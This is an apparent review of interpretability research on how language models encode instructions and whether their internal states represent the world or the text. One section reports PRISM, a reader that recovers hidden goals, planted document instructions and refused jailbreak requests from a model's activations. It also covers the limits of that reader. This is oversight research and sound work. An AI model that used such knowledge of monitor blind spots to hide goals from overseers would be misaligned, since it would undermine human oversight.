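### Two hundred ways of giving one instruction

Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 rephrasings of each instruction in their two pairs to test whether the state at the full stop depends on the wording. A simple probe on the activations identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. The activations for different tasks overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, so the separation depends on directions that the plot leaves out.

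Key words may explain part of this, as in the studies of paraphrases, since most requests for an antonym probably contain "antonym" or "opposite". Instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its comparative form, not its antonym" would test this.

### How the state could select what happens next

Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that an instruction vector selects which of the model's later components process the question. To examine this, they traced how information gets from each input token to the answer in the one-billion-parameter models. For a given input, one can treat each processing step as a fixed linear operation, so the output is a sum of contributions along many paths. There are too many paths to check, so they followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most. They kept the paths that would, on their own, put the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

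Usually, more of these paths started at the instruction's final full stop than at the other tokens examined. The instruction about flying was an exception, but it still fits the proposal. Its first sentence is a question about whether the animal can fly, and its second is a request to print "yes" or "no". Most of the paths started at the full stop after the first sentence, where the main request is already complete.

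The researchers then recorded which attention heads were on the paths from the end of the instruction. The pattern for the comparative and the antonym was nearly the same in the earliest layers but differed in later ones. They interpret this to mean that shared early processing turns the instruction into a state that determines which later heads handle "cold". One set of heads would lead to "colder" and another to "hot".

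This evidence is suggestive, but the difference between tasks rests mainly on plots. The similarity scores that Bigoulaeva and colleagues give for heads compare two settings of the tracing method (following each head to one token or to two), not the two tasks. The method is also much less stable beyond the earliest layers. Between the two settings, the similarity of the active heads was 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers, but only 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. And because the tracing involved no interventions, it can't show that changing the instruction vector would switch the later heads.

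A selector would also fall between content and cue. Unlike a cue tied to one phrase, it would respond to the same request across many wordings. But it would only choose among routines the model has already learned, which is less than representing whatever an instruction asks for. A good test would be a request that combines two tasks, such as giving the comparative form of an adjective's antonym ("hotter" for "cold"), because the model may have no learned routine for the combination.

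### What instruction tuning changes

Base models seem to form instruction vectors without any tuning, plausibly because ordinary text, such as exercise books, contains many requests followed by responses, so distinguishing one request from another helps predict what comes next. But a request in ordinary text can also be followed by another request or a comment, so the vector needn't make a response very likely. During instruction tuning, a suitable response nearly always follows, which should strengthen the connection between the vector and the heads that carry out the task.

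Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and call tuning indispensable for this ability to select. Some of their results fit this claim, as patching had larger effects in the tuned seven-billion-parameter models than in the base version. The one-billion-parameter models did not follow this pattern. On the question about flying, the best gain was 0.17 in the base model and 0.05 after instruction tuning.

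Davidson and colleagues tested how tuning affects function vectors. In OLMo-2-7B, vectors from instructions became more effective after instruction tuning and again after preference training, while a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. They also added vectors from tuned models to the matching base models. In three cases, the base model came close to the accuracy that the tuned model reached with the same vectors. In the Llama-3.2 models, adding the vectors had little effect or made performance slightly worse.

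The three successful transfers suggest that those base models already had the routines and could select them when given a suitable vector. Tuning may therefore mainly change the vector that an instruction produces. This is compatible with the probes' 98% accuracy on base models, because two requests can produce distinguishable states that are not in the form later layers respond to.

### Reading a list of instructions from activations

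A real request often contains several instructions at once, as the box example does. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a system of the same name to recover a list of these instructions from a model's activations.

Gressel and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, respond to a prompt. PRISM then takes the activations from one middle layer at the last 128 tokens of the response and converts them into vectors that a language model can take as input. An adapted copy of Qwen3.5-9B receives these vectors, but not the text of the prompt or response, and writes a list of instructions. The researchers first trained this copy to reproduce known lists, then used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging its lists.

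Two measures describe how good a list is. Let $I$ be the set of instructions in the prompt and $\hat I$ the set that PRISM reports. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of instructions in } I \text{ that } \hat I \text{ recovers}}{|I|}, \qquad \text{false reports} = \frac{\text{number of unsupported items in } \hat I}{|\hat I|}$$

The tests used 1,000 prompts of four kinds. For comparison, GPT-5.5 tried to infer the instructions from the text of the response alone. In another test, the researchers kept the response fixed but stopped its tokens from attending to the prompt while they recorded the activations:

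| Kind of prompt | Coverage | False reports | Coverage, GPT-5.5 with response text only | Coverage, prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.002 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| Constraints on role, style or format | 0.761 | 0.022 | 0.444 | 0.481 |
| Hidden goals given to the assistant | 0.646 | 0.008 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
| Instructions planted in a document | 0.685 | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.412 |
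| Average | 0.767 | 0.020 | 0.590 | 0.538 |

For ordinary requests, a reader can infer nearly all of the instruction from the response alone. If the response is a recipe for lentil soup, the reader can tell that somebody asked for one. PRISM's high coverage on these requests is therefore weak evidence about what the activations contain beyond the response.

Blocking the prompt reduced coverage from 0.761 to 0.481 for constraints and from 0.646 to 0.328 for hidden goals, so the activations normally carry information from the prompt that the response doesn't reveal. The size of the drop is less certain, because PRISM had not been trained on activations from runs with the prompt blocked.

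GPT-5.5 is also an imperfect comparison because it wasn't trained to produce these lists, whereas PRISM had about 280,000 training examples. To measure what the activations add, researchers could train the same reader on the text of the response and compare the two.

A reader that writes text can also add instructions of its own, because it is a language model that has learned which instructions tend to go together. The measure of false reports misses some of these, because it counts an item as false only if nothing in the prompt, the list of instructions or the response supports it. For example, if PRISM reported "be brief" for the box instruction, the one-word answer "clé" would support it, so the item might not count as false even though the user never asked for brevity. PRISM therefore rarely reports items with no basis (the rate is 0.020), but some of the items it reports may not have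 been in the activations as instructions.

### Holding an instruction without following it

Even an accurate list doesn't show which instructions the model followed. Gressel and colleagues based their reference lists on the prompts alone and didn't mark which instructions affected the response. But they tested PRISM both on prompts where the model followed the instructions in question and on prompts where it almost always refused:

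| Instructions | Did the model follow them? | Share that PRISM recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in a document | yes, by selection | 0.676 |
| Hidden goals | yes, by selection | 0.844 |
| Harmful requests from WildJailbreak | in 0 of 1,500 cases | 0.615 |
| Requests from DeceptionBench | in 9 of 300 cases | 0.871 |

Recovery rates are about the same in the first two rows as in the others, so recovering an instruction is not a good sign that the model is following it. When a model refuses a request, its activations apparently still encode the request, as the model would need them to in order to refuse the right thing.

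The comparison is rough because the prompts differ in more than whether the model complied. Refusals also often name the request, so a reader could infer some requests from the refusal alone. A better test would hold the instruction constant. A researcher could run the box instruction in many settings, including some that lead the model to answer "key" in English, and check whether the state at the end of the instruction predicts the language of the answer. They could then copy that state from a run that produced "clé" into one that produced "key". If the answer changed to "clé", the request for French had probably been lost or weakened in the second run. If not, the model might have had the request but failed to use it.

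Luo and colleagues came close to this test with their image tasks. When they gave the model Idefics2 several text examples followed by an image, it answered correctly 18% of the time, compared with 14% for always giving the most common answer in the examples. When it failed, it typically described the image instead of doing the task. They then took the task vector produced by the same kind of text examples and inserted it into a run on the image alone, at the last token before the answer. Accuracy rose to 51%. The examples had specified the task well enough for the model to perform it, but the model mostly failed to apply it until they inserted the vector.

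## Whether the internal states are about the world, the text or nothing

Suppose a researcher finds an activation pattern that occurs when a text puts the key in Box B, and shows that changing the pattern changes the model's answers. It's tempting to label the pattern "the key is in Box B". But "the text puts the key in Box B" would fit the same results, and so might "'B' is the likely next word after 'The key is in Box'". The labels agree for most texts but come apart in unusual cases:

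| Situation | "The key is in Box B" | "The text puts the key in Box B" | "'B' is the likely next word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user really moved the key | true | true | true |
| The user lied about moving it | false | true | true |
| The user moved it, and the text goes on to quote a pupil who always names the wrong box | true | true | false |

The problem of determinate content is to explain what makes one of these labels the right one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for what the pattern stands for, which makes it easy to find a pattern and assume that its content is settled.

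It can also be unclear what an animal's internal states are about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses Nicholas Shea's example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. Frogs kept this habit because the black things were usually flies, so the frog's task is to catch flies, and it fails when it catches something else. Pretraining doesn't settle in this way whether a model's states are about the world or the text, because it rewards the model for predicting a false sentence if people are likely to write it. And since a model learns about keys only through words about keys, a state that correlates with either will usually correlate with both.

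The pattern could also be about nothing. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them to track it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings to illustrate natural information, which it distinguishes from representation. For representation, it also requires later processing to respond to what a state is about, not just to the state's position among other states.

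Whether a model's internal states are about the world, the text or nothing is hard to test directly, because the network's later layers respond only to numbers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a more practical criterion based on use. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. It represents the streets because people use it to get around, but it doesn't represent the ink because nobody uses it for anything to do with ink. The criterion rules out many things that a state carries information about but isn't used for. Yetman stays neutral on whether models represent the text or the world.

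### Testing for information, use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns the three conditions for representation into experiments with probes. Let $h$ be the activation and $Z$ the property in question, such as which box holds the key.

To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to predict $Z$ from $h$ and tries it on new texts. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ without the activation, and $L$ is the probe's average loss, both in bits, then the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is at least

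$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

If the key is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about the key's location.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher changes the activation so that the probe becomes less certain about the key's location, without changing the readings of probes for other properties. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the change. If the model gave "B" a probability of 99% before, it should now divide its probability between "A" and "B". If it answers in German instead, the change probably damaged something else. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read an activation, so Harding requires these changes to show up on every plausible probe, which in practice means training several.

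The test for error starts from a wrong output. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone suggests that it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To check, the researcher moves the activation until probes read "noun", and sees whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. If $g$ is the probe's reading, $p$ the true value and $a$ the correction, the correction has to satisfy

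$$D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the reading is from the truth. As before, readings of other properties should hardly change.

In the running example, suppose that a longer text finally returns the key to Box A, but the model says it is in Box B. The researcher checks what the probe reads and then corrects the state to "A" if necessary:

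| Probe's reading before the correction | Answer after the correction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | The state was wrong and caused the wrong answer |
| B | B | The model answers from something else, or the correction missed what it uses |
| undecided | A | The model had lost track of the key |
| A | no correction needed | The state was right, and the mistake arose elsewhere |

Only the first row is a clear case of false representation. Harding's formal definition would also count the third row, because it mentions only the improvement after the correction. Checking the reading first avoids counting the third row.

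A strong enough push towards "A" might also produce the answer "A" no matter what caused the mistake. The researcher could test this by applying the same push in the fourth case, where the state already reads "A". If it fixed as many answers there, the push would be supplying the answer instead of repairing a false state.

The test requires a true value to correct towards, and that value depends on whether the state is about the text or the world. If the user lied about returning the key to Box A, the key is still in Box B. The model's answer "B" is then wrong about the text but right about the boxes, so whether changing it to "A" improves it depends on the model's task. Harding stipulates the task to set the grounding problem aside. Her tests can show that a state works as a representation in a given task, but not whether it is about the text or the world.

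Yetman sets no separate condition for error and ties representation to robust behaviour rather than success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Similarly, a model imitating the pupil who always names the wrong box needs an accurate record of where the key is to be reliably wrong.

### Board states and maps

Some of the best-known evidence that models track more than word patterns comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. In 2023, K. Li and colleagues found that it had developed an internal record of the board, and that changing this record changed the moves it predicted. They found that the record was nonlinear, so a simple probe might miss it. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also cite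 2023 work by Nanda and colleagues that relied on linear methods.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats Othello as the strongest case of a model recovering a hidden state from sequences, but also as a special one, because the game is finite and has strict rules, and the moves completely determine the board. The Othello result is good evidence against the view that such networks store only which move tends to follow which. But it can't show whether the state represents the text or the world, because a state that tracks the moves will automatically be right about the board. A text about a key, by contrast, can be wrong about which box the key is in.

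Ordinary language models also have states that resemble maps. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a standard three-dimensional colour space with the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models. Words for similar colours produced somewhat similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Along certain directions, the activations for events were ordered by date. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo used this kind of information about location. When they pushed the activation for a city away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models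 were already doing about as well as they could.

All these models are old now, but the question of what such a map is about is the same for newer ones.

### What a map has to do to be about a place

A structural correspondence is a mapping $f$ from internal states to other things that preserves a pattern of relations. If $R$ is a relation between states and $S$ a relation between the things, then

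$$R(x,y) \iff S\big(f(x), f(y)\big)$$

One internal state might lie between two others exactly when the corresponding event happened between the other two events. The relations can be of different kinds, so distances between activations can correspond to distances on the ground.

Such correspondences are too common to give a state content by themselves. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, yet nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. He therefore holds that internal states represent something only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relations between those states, and the system's success depends on how well those relations match the thing represented.

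There is some evidence that differences between a model's internal states affect its output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a vector that turns a state that would produce "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other runs could turn "China" into "Beijing", though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

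It is harder to show that a model's success depends on a match with the world. Colour words occur in patterns that reflect how colours resemble each other, so a map of the words will look like a map of the colours. To distinguish matching the world from matching the text, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continues to answer "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but still correctly predicts what people write.

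Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks that training determines which of these counts as failure, and that human feedback can give a model the task of getting facts right. But a model that has only been pretrained could still use a map of the real world as a step towards predicting text. For instance, it might start from the real capitals and then change them to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

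Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model relies on. The researcher would adjust the activations for countries and cities to fit either the real capitals or the pairs that occur together most often, such as Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. For a pretrained model, the adjustment that improves text prediction more would reveal which correspondence the model relies on. Chen and colleagues instead scored pretrained models against the facts, and they tested only the real geography.

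Even the improved experiment might too easily suggest that the internal states are about the world. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", but the sentence "The capital of Australia is" usually continues with "Canberra". A sceptic could say that the model tracks these more specific statistics, which match the real capitals almost perfectly. Questions that most people answer wrongly would be a better test, because even the most specific statistics would differ from the facts.

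### Inherited content and correction by the world

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* takes a position between these alternatives, arguing that people refer to things through referential profiles, which include descriptions, inferences and ways of correcting each other. A profile for Paris, for example, includes being able to tell the city in France from the one in Texas. The paper concludes that a model's states can be about cities, but only derivatively, because the model gets such profiles only from the traces they leave in text. It treats findings such as features for particular entities as indirect evidence for this.

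The account works better for Paris than for the key, because people have written about Paris for centuries, but this key appears only in one short instruction. The model has to combine what it has learned about keys in general with what the user typed. It's also unclear what would make an inherited profile wrong, since it will probably include any mistake about Paris that most people share. People's habit of correcting each other might determine what counts as a mistake, but a model no longer takes part in that once its training ends.

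Reynolds makes correction the central issue. He calls an output answerable to something if a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces or accepts. A model can inherit some answerability because people corrected their texts against the facts and those corrections left traces. What it inherits depends on what the corrections were for, since a model trained on propaganda inherits corrections that were made to persuade people.

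Inherited answerability doesn't help with new errors. If somebody secretly takes the key out of Box B after the user has typed the instruction, a text-only model can't detect the change. Connecting it to a camera would help, but Reynolds thinks that to correct itself, a system also has to register the mismatch, check its answer in a way that doesn't repeat the original error, work out what is wrong and change the answer in time.

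A text-only model may be able to refer to the key even though nothing that happens to the key can correct the model. Reynolds accepts that a state could have content without being correctable in this way, and he is probably right. Someone who hears by phone that the key is in Box B can't check either, but they still have a belief about the key, and that belief is false if somebody has taken the key.

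A more plausible view, and one closer to the function theory of content, is that a state's history must include correction by the world at some point. The world corrected the people who wrote the pretraining text, but it never corrected the model directly during pretraining. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether this indirect correction is enough.

A model with a camera would allow a more direct test. A researcher could show it a key in Box A while the text places it in Box B, then check whether the model's internal state matches the picture or the text. If the state matched whichever was more reliable, it would be hard to describe it as a record of the text.

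### Comparing a state with what the model says

A model's internal state might also disagree with its answer. Propositional probes are meant to detect this by reading out whole statements, such as "Ann is a nurse" and "Bob is a pilot", which researchers can compare with what the model says. The probes form these statements by combining information about the names and jobs with information about which name goes with which job.

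Harding imagines giving GPT-3 the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell". GPT-3 identifies the patient as unwell, but when "he" replaces "she", it identifies the doctor instead. Perhaps it represents the doctor as male. If earlier text had described the doctor as a woman, a propositional probe could help show whether the model had failed to record this or had recorded it but still relied on a stereotype.

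If a probe's reading of the model's internal states disagrees with the model's answer, the reading can't simply be a prediction of that answer. This counts against the "likely next word" label. But the reading could still be a record of the text, since the researchers use the text to decide whether the reading is correct.

Other probes are meant to detect whether the model treats a sentence as true. According to Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell reported such a probe in 2023 and said it extracted the model's "internal belief". Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of this kind had trouble generalising to new sentences, so the probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training examples. They also argued that a state has to drive behaviour to count as a belief. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions on the activations.

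Researchers can also ask a model what it represents. Some states seem especially available for verbal report, such as those in the verbalizable workspace, where swapping concepts had a decisive effect. But a model can also guess what it represents from what it has learned about language models in general. Early studies of self-knowledge measured only whether a model's reports were accurate, so they couldn't rule out such guessing. Binder and colleagues later tested whether a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

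In 2025, Lindsey inserted states into a model and examined its reports about them. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the results show only that the model could notice an intervention, not that it had direct access to the inserted content. Even a reliable report wouldn't show whether a state is about the key or the text, because a model would probably say "The key is in Box B" either way.

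### How probes and patches can mislead

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself. For example, the activation at the end of the box instruction might encode "key", "move", "A" and "B" separately but not the key's final location. A powerful probe could compute the location from these, even if the model never did. Harding therefore suggests using linear probes and choosing the smallest one that succeeds.

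Linear probes can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, though. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that small networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude, an encoding that linear probes aren't suited to detect. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causally relevant variable nonlinearly, which supports using linear probes but doesn't guarantee that they will find every variable.

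Interventions are difficult to interpret because one activation can carry information about many properties. Harding's example is "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave" for the missing word. If erasing the information about which nouns are singular removes this difference, the model may have used that information. But the erasure might also have damaged the model's information about the sentence's structure, so that it no longer connects the verb with "man".

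Erasing information about the key's location could likewise erase information about which box the text mentioned last. Harding recommends using texts where such properties vary independently. She also suggests making the smallest change that works and comparing it with random changes of the same size.

An intervention can also put the model into a state that no text would produce, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. An activation copied from another run is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the activations around it. In the beaker experiment, for example, the combined encoding matched no actual text.

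### When any mapping is allowed

Even when interventions work perfectly, they may prove less than they seem to. Researchers often want to show that a network implements a particular algorithm, such as one that stores the key's location and updates it after every move. Geiger and colleagues define this using a mapping $\tau$ from states of the network $\mathcal{L}$ to states of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. A second mapping, $\omega$, pairs each intervention $i$ on the network with one on the algorithm. The two match if

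$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

How much this shows depends on which mappings are allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, where the system has to determine whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Another system might compare only the first pair and compute the final answer directly from all four objects. No single part of that system represents whether the second pair matches, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine this, so a suitable mapping can still be used to recover it.

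Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result. If the mapping can take any form, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided it is large enough and meets some technical assumptions. Finding a mapping on which a model stores the key's location would therefore mean little, although the required mappings were very hard to find in experiments. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, but that restriction needs its own justification.

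The same freedom makes it easy to explain errors away. Suppose a model tracks the key correctly except after exactly five moves. We could say either that it uses the ordinary algorithm and misrepresents the key's location after five moves, or that it perfectly implements an algorithm with an exception for five moves and so never misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and may predict more, or because the larger system treats the unusual answers as errors.

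They argue that a good explanation should also predict what a model will do in new cases. In one of their examples, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers might locate the relevant states using prices in one currency and then try prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that states located this way, with only linear mappings, helped predict how a model would do on such variants.

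A researcher studying the key could fit a mapping on English texts about boxes and apply it unchanged to German stories about coats in different rooms. If the mapping failed on the new stories, it might have captured only something peculiar to the original texts. Some of the new stories should include a character who lies about where a coat is, to test whether the state matches what the character says or the coat's location according to the story as a whole.
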